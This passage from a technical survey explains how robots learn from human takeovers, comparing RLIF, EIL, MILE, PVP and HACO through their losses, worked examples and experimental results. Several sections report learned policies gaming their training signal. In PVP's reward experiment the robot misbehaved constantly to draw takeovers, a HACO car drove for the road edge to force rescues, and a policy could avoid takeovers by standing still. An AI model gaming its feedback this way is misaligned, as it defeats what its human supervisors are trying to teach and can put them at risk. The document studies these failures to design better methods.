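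Pronovost and colleagues then delayed each intervention by a fixed number of steps:

| Delay (steps) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF success rate | 62% | 46% | 27% | 44% | 39% | 35% | 1% | 2% |

The margins of error reach 27 percentage points, so the variation between 4 and 20 steps means little, but the sharp drop at 32 steps is clear. RIFT stayed at about 99% throughout.

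Missed interventions hurt performance less than late ones. When the supervisor missed 60% of the steps that called for an intervention, RLIF still succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 66% with none missed. Even with 99% missed, it succeeded 20% of the time. Random misses only reduce the average penalty for a bad action, whereas a delay moves the penalty to a different action.

In all these tests, a policy trained on the true task reward simulated the human supervisor, and each intervention ended the run instead of handing over control. Pronovost and colleagues chose this setup because they could not have controlled a real person's threshold or delay precisely. Their results show how RLIF responds to a supervisor with a given threshold and delay, but not which thresholds and delays real supervisors have.

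## What it means when the human does not intervene

In most steps of an intervention log, the robot acts and nobody stops it. In Peng and colleagues' PVP experiments with a driving simulator, people were in control for 19% of steps with a gamepad, 26% with a steering wheel and 37% with a keyboard. HG-DAgger discards the steps without a takeover, intervention-weighted regression copies the robot's actions in them, and RLIF gives nearly all of them a reward of 0.

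Not intervening can count as approval. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argued that a person who could take over but doesn't has implicitly judged the robot's behavior to be good enough. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), trains the robot on this implicit judgment as well as on the takeovers.

### The good-enough region

Many tasks have several acceptable solutions, and the person often doesn't care which one the robot picks. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, therefore assume a set $G$ of good-enough state-action pairs. While the robot stays in $G$, the person leaves it alone, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as the robot leaves $G$, the person takes over and steers it back. The robot should spend as little time as possible outside $G$ and copy the person's actions during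 takeovers.

The robot can't observe $G$, so EIL guesses at it from the timing of takeovers. It labels three stretches of each run:

- **Good enough:** the robot's own steps, except for the last fraction $\alpha_L$ of them before a takeover.
- **Bad:** that last fraction $\alpha_L$ of the robot's steps and, optionally, the first fraction $\alpha_E$ of the person's steps.
- **Intervention:** all of the person's steps.

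If the robot drives for 60 steps before a takeover and $\alpha_L = 0.25$, the first 45 steps count as good enough and the last 15 count as bad. The fraction $\alpha_E$ is for takeovers that begin in a bad position. The person's first few actions may be the best available there, but the robot should still learn to stay out of that position, so those first steps get two labels.

### One score with three constraints

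EIL learns a score $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and the policy chooses the action with the lowest score. This $Q$ is a cost, so low is good, and it doesn't estimate future rewards. With a threshold $B$, which Spencer and colleagues set to 0, the labels become constraints:

- For a good-enough step, $Q(s,a) \le B$.
- For a bad step, $Q(s,a) > B$.
- For an intervention step, $Q(s,a) < Q(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$.

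A good-enough label therefore constrains the policy much less than an instruction to copy the action would. If the human does not intervene when the robot drifts toward the wall at 0.58 m, drifting must score no higher than $B$ there. Another action may score even lower, in which case the policy will choose it.

Constraints that are either satisfied or broken are hard to train on, so EIL replaces them with hinge losses. A hinge loss is zero when the constraint holds and otherwise grows in proportion to the violation:

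$$\ell_{\text{good}} = \max(0,\, Q(s,a) - B), \qquad \ell_{\text{bad}} = \max(0,\, B - Q(s,a)),$$

$$\ell_{\text{int}} = \sum_{a'} \max(0,\, Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')).$$

The total loss is $\ell_{\text{good}} + \ell_{\text{bad}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{int}}$, and $\lambda = 1$ worked well in the experiments. After each round of supervised driving, EIL adds the new steps to all the earlier ones and refits the score.

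### Where the bad stretch begins

In the running example, the robot drifts toward the wall at 6 cm per step and the person takes over at 0.40 m. EIL counts some of the robot's steps before the takeover as bad, and the labels depend on how many. The table assumes that nobody takes over again soon after step 5.

| Step | Distance to wall | Who drives | Label if the last 2 steps are bad | Label if the last 15 steps are bad |
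|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 m | robot | good enough | bad |
| 1 | 0.52 m | robot | bad | bad |
| 2 | 0.46 m | robot | bad | bad |
| 3 | 0.40 m | person | intervention | intervention |
| 4 | increasing | person | intervention | intervention |
| 5 | increasing | robot | good enough | good enough |

Spencer and colleagues used 15 steps for their own robot, a small car that plans 15 steps ahead, because they reasoned that it usually gets into trouble by following a plan it made 15 steps earlier. In the corridor, 15 steps of drifting cover 0.90 m, so the bad stretch would reach back to the middle of the corridor.

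The right length also depends on the person. For the slow supervisor, who wants 0.7 m of clearance and needs one second to react, the right length is five steps, because the robot was at 0.70 m five steps before the takeover. For the prompt supervisor, who accepts anything above 0.4 m, those five labels are too harsh. Both take over at the same moment, so choosing $\alpha_L$ requires knowledge that the log doesn't contain.

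### What the guarantee covers

Spencer and colleagues prove a guarantee for EIL in terms of *regret*. This is the average loss of the policies used in $N$ rounds, minus the average loss of the single best policy in hindsight. If $L^*_N$ is the loss of that best policy and $\rho_N$ is the regret, then at least one of the $N$ policies satisfies

$$\text{expected loss in the states it visits itself} \;\le\; L^*_N + \rho_N .$$

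Behavior cloning has no such guarantee. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upward at some minimum rate everywhere, $\rho_N$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$. Hinge losses are piecewise linear, so they need an extra term, such as a penalty on large parameters, to be strongly convex.

The theorem also applies to each part of the loss separately, so a robot could learn from a stop button alone, without any human driving. HG-DAgger also has a guarantee, but only for copying recoveries. Spencer and colleagues give a small example in which going left leads to a state where the expert always takes over. HG-DAgger can copy the expert's recovery perfectly and still go left every time, because its loss is already zero.

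However, a low hinge loss doesn't ensure that the robot avoids takeovers. If every action in every state scores exactly $B$, the loss is zero on all three kinds of label, but no action ranks above any other. The original constraints rule this out for bad and intervention steps, but the hinge losses as written do not. Requiring each constraint to hold by some margin would fix this. The guarantee also assumes the labels are correct, which they may not be if the supervisor wasn't watching. The experiments are better evidence than the guarantee that the method works.

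### Training a small car in about a minute of human control

The test vehicle was a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short maneuvers. It scored each one using a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the sharpness of the turn. Training started from deliberately bad weights and one full demonstration.

In simulation, EIL learned to drive along a hallway and around a right turn with fewer human-controlled steps, and fewer steps overall, than cloning, DAgger or HG-DAgger. But the simulated expert behaved as EIL assumes: it used the same kind of score as the robot and took over whenever the score of the robot's action exceeded a threshold.

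Spencer and colleagues also varied this threshold and found that training went best at intermediate values. An expert who intervened too readily kept the car from making mistakes it could learn from, and one who hardly intervened gave it too little feedback.

With a real car and a human expert, they counted how many steps each method needed before the car consistently got around the right turn without a collision:

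| Method | Human-controlled steps | Total steps | Jerkiness of steering | Average distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

EIL's 311 steps amount to about one minute of human control. HG-DAgger needed fewer steps, but its car weaved down the track, probably because it had learned only from abrupt recoveries. The approved steps seem to have taught the EIL car to drive smoothly, though it still drove much closer to obstacles than the person did. The supervisor had accepted a distance of about 0.40 m, and nothing in the training favored a larger one.

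The human expert in this test tried to take over at about the same level of danger each time. In a third experiment, a racing game, the expert was a neural network that often scored similar-looking situations very differently. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving, because some labels contradicted each other. Spencer and colleagues expect a novice supervisor to have a similar effect.

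### Approval by degrees

EIL treats every uninterrupted step outside the bad stretch as equally approved. *MILE*, by Korkmaz and Bıyık, instead models how likely the person was to let the robot continue. In their example, a household robot moves quickly toward a jar at the edge of a countertop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, so not intervening when the jar is glass is stronger evidence that they expect no accident.

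In MILE's gate, a takeover becomes likely once the person's own action seems better than the robot's expected one by more than the effort $c$. Suppose a person is sure the robot will steer toward the wall, and the only alternative is to steer away. The formula then gives these chances that they do nothing:

| How much better it is to steer away | Chance of no takeover, $c = 1$ | Chance of no takeover, $c = 3$ |
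|---|---|---|
| −2 (the person prefers the wall side) | 86% | 99.9% |
| 0 (indifferent) | 84% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 24% | 86% |
| 4 | 2% | 17% |

When taking over is easy and the human doesn't do it at a given step, that is strong evidence that they had no serious objection. It barely helps us tell whether they were indifferent or enthusiastic, since the first two rows are almost the same. If taking over is a nuisance, the human usually won't do it even when they have a moderate objection.

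These probabilities also depend on what the person expects the robot to do. With $c = 1$, a person who thinks steering away is better by 4 but is sure the robot will do so anyway does nothing 84% of the time, even if the robot is about to steer into the wall.

### Training on the chance of a takeover

MILE doesn't need to learn the values $Q$ separately. Because it assumes action probabilities proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, a difference in value equals a difference in log-probability:

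$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') = \log \pi_h(a \mid s) - \log \pi_h(a' \mid s).$$

Replacing the values in the gate and averaging over the actions the person might intend gives

$$P(I=1 \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_h}\Big[\Phi\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}\big[\log \pi_h(a \mid s) - \log \pi_h(a' \mid s)\big] - c\Big)\Big].$$

The learner puts its own policy $\pi_n$ in place of $\pi_h$ and uses a second network for $\hat\pi$, the person's expectations of the robot. If $\hat p(s)$ is the resulting chance of a takeover, the loss for continuous actions is

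$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[I \log \hat p(s) + (1-I)\log(1-\hat p(s))\big] \;-\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{I=1}\big[\log \pi_n(a_h \mid s)\big],$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. The first part trains both networks to predict when the person takes over, and the second part is ordinary cloning. Only the policy drives the robot after training.

On a step without a takeover, only the term $\log(1-\hat p(s))$ has any effect. The update is small if the predicted takeover probability $\hat p(s)$ was already low, and large if it was close to 1. The update can shift the policy toward what the person is modeled as expecting the robot to do, or change the model of those expectations. The robot's recorded action $a_n$ doesn't appear in this loss, so MILE does not directly treat the lack of a takeover as approval of that action.

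### Results with MILE

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a simulated lunar lander and on three simulated robot-arm tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. Training used 15 supervised episodes, with takeovers in fewer than 30% of steps. MILE had the best success rate on the drawer and button tasks, tied with RLIF on the peg task, and tied with HG-DAgger and intervention-weighted regression on the lander. When training continued one episode at a time on the drawer and peg tasks, MILE matched the simulated expert within 10 episodes and then outperformed it. The simulated supervisors used MILE's own gate to decide when to take over, which probably helped MILE.

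A test with a real robot arm and a real person is more convincing. The robot had to put an octagonal block through the matching hole in a box, starting from a policy that couldn't do it. MILE succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of three supervised attempts each, while the imitation methods it was compared with hardly improved.

In a further study with 10 people, who were in control about 30–40% of the time, MILE predicted takeovers better than both a rule that always predicts no takeover and a neural network trained to predict takeovers directly. This supports the model as a description of real supervisors, but the study was small and covered only one task.

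Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their gate ignores what happened before the current step, although people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers tend to follow a period without progress, which also suggests that history matters. The gate is also limited because it assumes that people know roughly what the robot will do.

### When doing nothing is not approval

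If $G$ means whatever behavior the supervisor leaves alone, then any behavior that draws no intervention is good enough by definition. A robot that stays in this $G$ will avoid takeovers, but it may do so by standing still, as Pronovost and colleagues warn. If $G$ means the behavior the supervisor finds acceptable, then not intervening is evidence of approval only if the supervisor would have noticed a problem and been able and willing to act.

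A supervisor who looks away for 10 seconds adds 50 uninterrupted steps to the corridor log. EIL labels them all as acceptable unless a takeover follows soon afterward. These steps may do more damage to a policy trained with MILE, because a missing takeover changes the model most when MILE had predicted one with high probability.

The reluctant supervisor wants the robot to stay 0.7 m from the wall but lets it drive at 0.45 m, so EIL counts every step there as good enough. No choice of $\alpha_L$ helps, because there is no takeover to count back from. MILE can account for reluctance through $c$, but only if someone sets $c$ correctly for this supervisor.

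What a person's decision not to intervene reveals about their trust in a robot depends on the stakes. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), people watched a robot clear a table. They earned 1, 2 or 3 points when it successfully moved a bottle, a can or a wine glass, and lost 0, 4 or 9 points when it dropped one. Taking over earned nothing. Someone who wants the most points should let the robot move the glass only if they think it has at least a 75% chance of succeeding, and the can only if they think it has at least a 67% chance. They should always let it move the bottle, even if they expect it to fail, so not intervening then reveals nothing about their opinion of the robot.

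Whether people intervene also depends on how much they trust the robot. In the same experiments, people who didn't yet trust the robot stopped it from moving the glass, although it was fully capable of doing so. People intervened significantly less when the robot moved the bottles first, even though its skill was the same. Too much trust causes the opposite error, a failure to intervene when needed. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) notes that a trusting supervisor may stop watching, or may see something odd and assume that the robot knows better.

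However, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, found that people missed fewer mistakes, not more, when the robot was better. Sixty people supervised a real robot arm that would have failed in either 75% or 25% of trials without help. They missed 11.3% of the necessary corrections with the weaker robot and 2.8% with the better one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people gave the weaker robot the benefit of the doubt and held the better one to a higher standard.

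These rates imply that about a quarter of the weak robot's uncorrected trials were failures, compared with about 1% of the better robot's. The paper reports these shares as 4.1% and 7.1%, which doesn't fit its other figures. If the miss rates are right, the lack of intervention is least reliable as a sign of approval early in training, when the robot performs worst.

A human may take over long after the robot's mistake, because they react slowly or because the harm appears late. Suppose the robot steers into the gap between a cart and the wall, and the human takes over 8 seconds (40 steps) later, when the gap turns out to be a dead end. If EIL labels only the 15 steps before a takeover as bad, it treats the decision to enter the gap as good enough. If it labels 40 steps as bad, it includes that decision but also a lot of careful driving.

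Zhu and colleagues had this problem when they tested EIL with late takeovers on a simulated highway. They tried bad stretches of 5 and 30 steps, and neither worked well. They settled on a version that counted only steps more than 30 steps before a takeover as approved. This version never finished a drive in their comparison, although it drove faster than the other methods. Their explanation is that the approvals made the learned costs too optimistic. Spencer and colleagues had expected badly chosen fractions to reduce EIL's performance only to about the level of HG-DAgger, but on the highway it did much worse. At a simulated roundabout, though, the two methods completed about the same share of drives.

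Instructions to supervisors can reduce these problems. In the PVP experiments, Peng and colleagues encouraged people to take over whenever the robot did something they wouldn't do themselves. If people follow that instruction, not intervening means that they would have done much the same as the robot, not just that they found its behavior good enough. But following it takes more work, and researchers can't tell from the log whether people kept doing so.

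### The objection to copying uninterrupted steps

In the PVP4Real paper, Peng and colleagues agree that the actions a person leaves alone can be considered compatible with what that person wants, but they object to imitating them. The robot's actions are unreliable, especially early on, and copying them one step at a time may let small errors build up. Imitation also requires someone to tune a cutoff that excludes the steps leading to a takeover.

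PVP4Real directs this objection at EIL, but the part about copying those actions applies more clearly to intervention-weighted regression, since EIL only requires their scores to be at or below $B$. The part about the cutoff applies to EIL, as the highway results show. PVP4Real instead uses the uninterrupted steps for TD learning. In the paper's own driving simulations, it completed more of the task than EIL with less expert help.

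### How many violations get past the supervisor

The 2023 PVP paper puts a number on the risk of missed mistakes. Let $C(s,a)$ be 1 if an action violates the person's intentions and 0 otherwise. The bound concerns the expected discounted number of violations while the person and the robot share control:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\kappa + \epsilon\,\psi}{1-\gamma}.$$

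- $\kappa$ is the highest probability, at any one step, that the robot's action is a violation and the person lets it through.
- $\epsilon$ is the highest probability that the person's own action is a violation.
- $\psi$ is the share of steps under human control.

In the proof, a violation happens at a given step either because the robot committed one and the person missed it, with probability at most $\kappa$, or because the person was in control and made a mistake, with probability at most $\epsilon\psi$. Summing these bounds over all steps with discount $\gamma$ gives $(\kappa+\epsilon\psi)/(1-\gamma)$.

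With $\kappa = \epsilon = 0.01$, $\psi = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is

$$\frac{0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.3}{0.01} = 1.3 .$$

If every step were a violation, the sum would be 100. At five steps per second in the corridor, a rate of 1.3% would mean a violation about every 15 seconds. That may be acceptable if a violation is a slightly crooked path, but not if it is a collision.

Missed violations account for 1.0 of the 1.3 bound, so the bound depends mostly on $\kappa$, which can't be determined from the log. In the study by Wang and colleagues, people supervising the weak robot let a failure through in about 8.5% of all trials. That rate is per trial rather than per step, but $\kappa = 0.085$ would raise the bound to about 8.8.

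Peng and colleagues also make their assumptions for the states a human driver would visit, but the proof requires those assumptions to hold in the states that occur under shared control. People may well make more mistakes when they take over just in front of a wall than in ordinary driving.

The bound covers only training under human supervision. If the robot proposes a violation on 25% of steps and the person stops all but one in 25 of them, $\kappa$ is 0.01 and the bound can still be 1.3. If the same robot drives alone through similar states, the discounted count of violations is about 25, and it could be higher because nobody steers the robot back after a mistake.

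## Proxy values as a substitute for reward

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) and its successor PVP4Real learn one function, $Q(s,a)$, from the log. When the human takes over, both methods treat the human's action as good and the robot's proposed action as bad. They also use every step, with or without a takeover, to learn how one situation leads to another. The robot then chooses the action with the highest value, as it would if $Q$ came from a reward.

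Peng and colleagues base PVP on the fact that value-based reinforcement learning steers a policy toward actions with high Q-values, wherever those values come from. An algorithm can therefore write the human's judgments directly into $Q$ without using a reward.

### Labels on some steps, TD learning on all of them

On flagged steps, PVP fits the value of the human's action to $+1$ and the value of the overridden proposal to $-1$:

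$$J^{\text{label}} = \mathbb{E}_{I=1}\big[(Q(s,a_h)-1)^2 + (Q(s,a_n)+1)^2\big].$$

A second loss covers every step in both buffers. It is the ordinary TD loss without the reward:

$$J^{\text{TD}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $a$ is the executed action, whether the human or the policy chose it. $\hat Q$ is a slowly changing copy of $Q$, which keeps the target from jumping with every update. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses.

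The TD loss does not indicate which actions are better. Alone, it would pull every value to 0, because when $\gamma$ is below 1, no other bounded values satisfy it everywhere. Nonzero values therefore come from human takeovers, and TD learning spreads them to earlier steps.

For continuous actions, PVP builds on TD3, which trains a policy $\mu(s)$ that outputs a single action. Each update changes the policy to increase $Q(s,\mu(s))$. For discrete actions, PVP builds on DQN, which picks the action with the highest value. DQN normally takes occasional random actions, but Peng and colleagues removed these because the people in their experiments found erratic robots tiring to supervise. The robot therefore never explores at random and depends heavily on the person to show it anything new.

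The label of $-1$ assumes that the person objected to $a_n$ in particular, but people saw the proposed action in advance in only one of the four simulated environments, a grid world called MiniGrid.

### Why rewards of +1 and −1 fail

In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues tried the simpler approach of using the labels as rewards, with $+1$ for human actions and $-1$ for overridden actions, and running ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy learned nothing, however much the person intervened.

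The first obstacle is that the log has no next state for an overridden action. Without one, there is no TD target that could include a reward of $-1$ for that action, so the only remaining rewards are the $+1$ rewards for steps under human control.

With those rewards, the robot gets the highest return when the person never gives back control. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a permanent takeover gives a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, while flawless driving without help gives 0. Peng and colleagues report that the robot learned to misbehave constantly so that the person would take control.

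Because a label is a value rather than a reward, it doesn't require a next state or accumulate over time. After ten seconds of human control, the label for each human action is still 1. RLIF avoids the first obstacle differently, by penalizing the step before the takeover.

Cai and colleagues compared labels on Q-values with labels on rewards in their work on robot-requested help. Their method, AIM, reverses the signs of the labels, so a high Q-value means a person would probably take over. It uses $Q$ only to decide when to ask for help and trains the policy by cloning. In simulated driving, it succeeded in 82% of test drives with Q-value labels and 61% with reward labels. Reward labels hurt performance less here than in PVP's preliminary experiment, probably because the policy wasn't trained to maximize them.

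### What changed from HACO

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, had already trained a simulated car on proxy values. Their method, HACO, has a simpler label loss:

$$Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h).$$

Minimizing it raises the value of the human's action and lowers the value of the robot's. HACO also samples actions from a learned distribution and gets a bonus for keeping it broad. A second function, $Q^{\text{int}}$, estimates the future cost of takeovers, and the policy maximizes $Q - Q^{\text{int}}$ plus the bonus.

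HACO charges this cost only at the first step of a takeover, and the amount depends on how far apart the two actions point:

$$C(s,a_n) = 1 - \frac{a_n^{\top} a_h}{\|a_n\|\,\|a_h\|}.$$

The cost is 0 if the robot's and supervisor's actions point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Li and colleagues chose this form because people react late. If the robot has already turned away from the wall when the supervisor grabs the joystick, the two actions roughly agree and the cost is close to 0. With RLIF, the same good turn would get a full penalty. However, HACO's cost ignores the size of the actions, so it treats gentle braking and an emergency stop as identical if the steering is straight.

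Two tests show how much HACO depended on this cost. With a constant cost of 1 per takeover, the car learned to stay where it started. Without any cost, it drove straight for the edge of the road, where the human would have to take over. Each test was a single run, but the car completed no test drives in either case.

The second failure is the same one that Peng and colleagues saw with rewards, and it occurs even though HACO's loss lowers the value of overridden actions. Li and colleagues explain that $Q$ describes the human and the robot driving together. A spot near the edge of the road has a high value if a person always rescues the car there, but that value is misleading without the person.

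PVP drops $Q^{\text{int}}$, the cosine cost and the bonus for randomness. It makes the policy deterministic, and it draws equally from separate human and robot buffers, whereas HACO used a single buffer. It also puts a limit on the labels, which is easiest to see by multiplying out its loss:

$$(Q(s,a_h)-1)^2 + (Q(s,a_n)+1)^2 = 2\big[Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\big] + Q(s,a_h)^2 + Q(s,a_n)^2 + 2.$$

The part in brackets is HACO's loss. It comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for learning from a fixed dataset. Such learning tends to overrate actions that the dataset doesn't contain, so CQL lowers their values relative to those of the recorded actions. This works when a reward determines roughly how large the values should be. With no reward, HACO's loss pushes $Q(s,a_h)$ upward with the same force however high it already is. The squared terms in PVP weaken that push as the value approaches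 1, where it vanishes.

Peng and colleagues found that the limit matters most with a gamepad, because people tend to push the stick as far as it will go. HACO keeps reinforcing these extreme actions, and in their tests it completed 0% of drives with a gamepad, 14% with a keyboard and 36% with a steering wheel. The limit may also be why PVP doesn't need a takeover cost. In PVP, a takeover is worth no more than doing what the human would have done, whereas in HACO its value has no upper limit.

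Later work has kept PVP's labels. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) trains a car to predict a distribution of values for each action. Training pulls this distribution toward 1 for human actions and toward $-1$ for overridden ones. A second distribution estimates how confident the policy should be.

### The cloning term in PVP4Real

PVP4Real keeps the two losses for $Q$. In its policy update, Peng and colleagues add behavior cloning on the flagged steps, so the policy minimizes

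$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_n}\big[Q(s,a)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{I=1}\big[\log \pi_n(a_h \mid s)\big].$$

In PVP, the human's action influences the policy only through $Q$. The labels fix $Q$ at two points in a continuous range of actions, and its values elsewhere depend on how the network generalizes. Suppose the robot proposes turning toward the wall at 0.2 rad/s and the person turns away at 0.6 rad/s. $Q$ has to rise from $-1$ to $+1$ between these two actions, but the labels don't determine whether it falls again beyond 0.6. If it keeps rising, the policy will turn too sharply. The cloning term pulls the policy back toward 0.6.

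Peng and colleagues justify the term by assuming that human actions are optimal. Like behavior cloning, PVP4Real therefore suffers when the person takes over clumsily. Unlike HG-DAgger, though, it also uses $Q$ to train the policy in states where nobody took over.

### Proxy values beside the wall

Neither paper calculates proxy values for the steps just before a takeover, but they are easy to calculate from the losses for the corridor example. The calculation here assumes that $\gamma = 0.9$, that the labels at step 3 hold exactly, and that no other action at steps 0 to 2 has a higher value than drifting.

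| Step | Distance to wall | Executed action | Source of its value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 m | toward the wall | TD | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.52 m | toward the wall | TD | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.46 m | toward the wall | TD | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.40 m | away from the wall (human) | label | 1 |
| 4 | increasing | away from the wall (human) | two opposite labels | 0 |
| 5 | increasing | along the corridor | TD | depends on later steps |

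The overridden proposal at step 3 gets $-1$, as intended. But the best action available at 0.40 m is the human's, with a value of 1, so the TD target for step 2 is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The targets for steps 1 and 0 are $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. These three steps made the takeover necessary, yet their targets are positive, whereas RLIF initially gives them negative values.

At step 4, the robot proposes the same action as the human, so that action is labeled both 1 and -1. The value $q$ that minimizes $(q-1)^2 + (q+1)^2$ is 0, halfway between good and bad. The action was correct, but it gets this value because the person was still holding the joystick.

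This also affects the earlier steps. TD learning pulls the value of the human's action at step 3 toward 0.9 times the best value at step 4. If that best value is 0 and the label and the TD loss count equally, the human's action settles at a value of 0.5. Steps 2, 1 and 0 then get values of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.36.

The backward spread can also help. RLIF gives a robot no reason to prefer driving to standing still if nobody objects to either. In the endless, uniform corridor with a single state, suppose a person once stopped the robot from steering into the wall and drove on. PVP's label on the person's action raises the value of driving on. Standing still leads back to the same state, so its value is only 0.9 times the value of driving on, and the robot drives. Under PVP, the robot moves toward situations where it has learned what the human would do. This is useful if a person has shown it how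 to move down the corridor, but harmful if it has only seen how to escape from a wall.

### What counteracts the reward for drifting

A positive value for drifting doesn't by itself make the robot drift, because the policy compares actions within one state. At 0.46 m, the robot has never tried steering away. But 0.46 m resembles 0.40 m, where steering away has a value of 1 and drifting has $-1$, so the network will probably assign a high value to steering away at 0.46 m too. The margin is thin, though, because with $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting in the PVP experiments, the target for drifting at step 2 is 0.99 instead of 0.9.

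TD3 provides a second safeguard. The TD loss takes the maximum over all actions at the next state, but TD3 can't search every possible speed, so it uses the action that the policy would choose there. Early in training, the policy at 0.40 m still steers toward the wall, an action with a value of $-1$. The target for step 2 is then $-0.9$, so the drift gets a low value. Once the policy has learned to steer away at 0.40 m, the target changes to $+0.9$. Drifting is less dangerous by then because the robot can recover, but a person who wants 0.7 m of clearance will still dislike it.

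If that person takes over again at 0.52 m, drifting there is directly labeled $-1$. Because half of each training batch comes from the human buffer, a few such labels can compete with a long record of uninterrupted drifting. The broad takeover instructions in the PVP experiments should produce early labels. The reluctant supervisor, who tolerates 0.45 m, provides no early labels.

PVP4Real's cloning term solves the problem at step 4 because it trains the policy to copy the human's action even though the labels cancel. At steps 0 to 2 there is no human action to copy, so the term can help only if the network generalizes from nearby states.

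AIM also deals with step 4 by labeling the robot's action only if it differs from the human's by more than a threshold. Because AIM reverses the signs, the backward spread also becomes useful. It gives high values to steps before a likely takeover, so the robot asks for help sooner. In Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues use separate Q-functions to keep a bonus on human actions from spreading backward in a similar way.

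### Simulated driving with human supervisors

The main test used MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates new roads, traffic and obstacles. People supervised a car on 50 training maps, and the car then drove alone on 50 other maps. The table shows the results when the supervisors used a keyboard. TD3 learned from the simulator's reward, without human help.

| Method | Human-controlled steps | Total steps | Crashes in training | Test drives completed |
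|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 85.7% |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 46.5% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 13.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 4.5% |
| Cloning of full demonstrations | 30,000 | – | – | 7.3% |
| TD3 with the simulator's reward | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 70% |

PVP completed the most drives and needed the least human control. People using intervention-weighted regression or HG-DAgger had to drive for more than three quarters of the session, which suggests that those cars never became competent enough to drive themselves for long.

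A car could crash and still complete a drive. The PVP car averaged 0.9 crashes per test drive, compared with 0.47 for TD3 and 0.39 for the human drivers. PVP also had more crashes in training than intervention-weighted regression or HG-DAgger, perhaps because the robot was in control more of the time.

Peng and colleagues recruited five college students with driving licenses and video game experience. They evaluated every saved version of each policy and reported the best one, which probably makes all the success rates somewhat too high. They report that PVP's rate varied by about 4 percentage points between repetitions, but they report no variation for HACO, HG-DAgger or intervention-weighted regression, so each of those figures seems to come from a single run. The gap between 86% and 46% is large enough that these problems probably don't change the ranking, but the exact sizes of the gaps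 are uncertain.

PVP also did well in the CARLA simulator, where the car's input is an overhead image of the road. It completed 73% of drives after 24,000 steps, and people controlled 6,600 of those steps. Intervention-weighted regression completed 60%, HG-DAgger 47% and HACO 40%. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, people used PVP to train a car in 16 minutes with 1,200 steps of human control. TD3 needed 300,000 steps to do about as well, 15 times as many as PVP used in total.

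These success rates measure task performance rather than what the supervisors wanted. A questionnaire came closer by asking them to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the car they had trained complied with their intentions. They rated PVP highest, at 4.8 on average, followed by intervention-weighted regression at 4.0 and HACO and HG-DAgger at 3.0 each. For stress, where a higher score means more relaxed, PVP got 4.7 and HACO 2.3. With five participants the averages are rough, and people may rate a car as compliant simply because it drives well.

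How a person drives can also differ from how they want the car to drive. Li and colleagues noticed that cars trained with HACO drove timidly and often gave way at intersections. They attribute this to the rescues, since people usually slow down to get a car out of danger. PVP gives the human's braking a label of $+1$ too, so it could also learn to drive timidly.

### Removing one part at a time

Peng and colleagues also tested PVP with parts removed or replaced. Each altered version appears to have had one run.

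| Version | Simulator | Human-controlled steps | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PVP | MetaDrive | 14,600 | 85.7% |
| No TD learning | MetaDrive | 13,500 | 22.0% |
| Simulator's reward added | MetaDrive | 12,800 | 75.5% |
| Full PVP | CARLA | 6,600 | 73% |
| No balanced sampling | CARLA | 2,800 | 33% |
| Robot's own steps discarded | CARLA | 4,200 | 33% |
| Simulator's reward added | CARLA | 4,400 | 47% |
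| Unlimited labels (CQL) | CARLA | 8,000 | 27% |

TD learning made the largest difference. Without it, PVP did worse than intervention-weighted regression, which ignores the overridden actions, although regression used far more human control. The labels alone are therefore not enough. The benefit of spreading values to states where nobody took over evidently outweighed any harm from valuing the drift toward a wall. AIM's success rate also fell without TD learning, from 82% to 57%.

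The robot's uninterrupted steps also mattered, as the drop from 73% to 33% in CARLA shows. Peng and colleagues point out that these steps show both what the human accepts and how the car responds to its controls. TD learning can pick up these responses even from steps nobody was watching.

The poor result with unlimited labels supports bounding the proxy values. Peng and colleagues found that without the bound, these values became much larger, and the values of executed actions were hard to tell apart from those of the actions the robot proposed.

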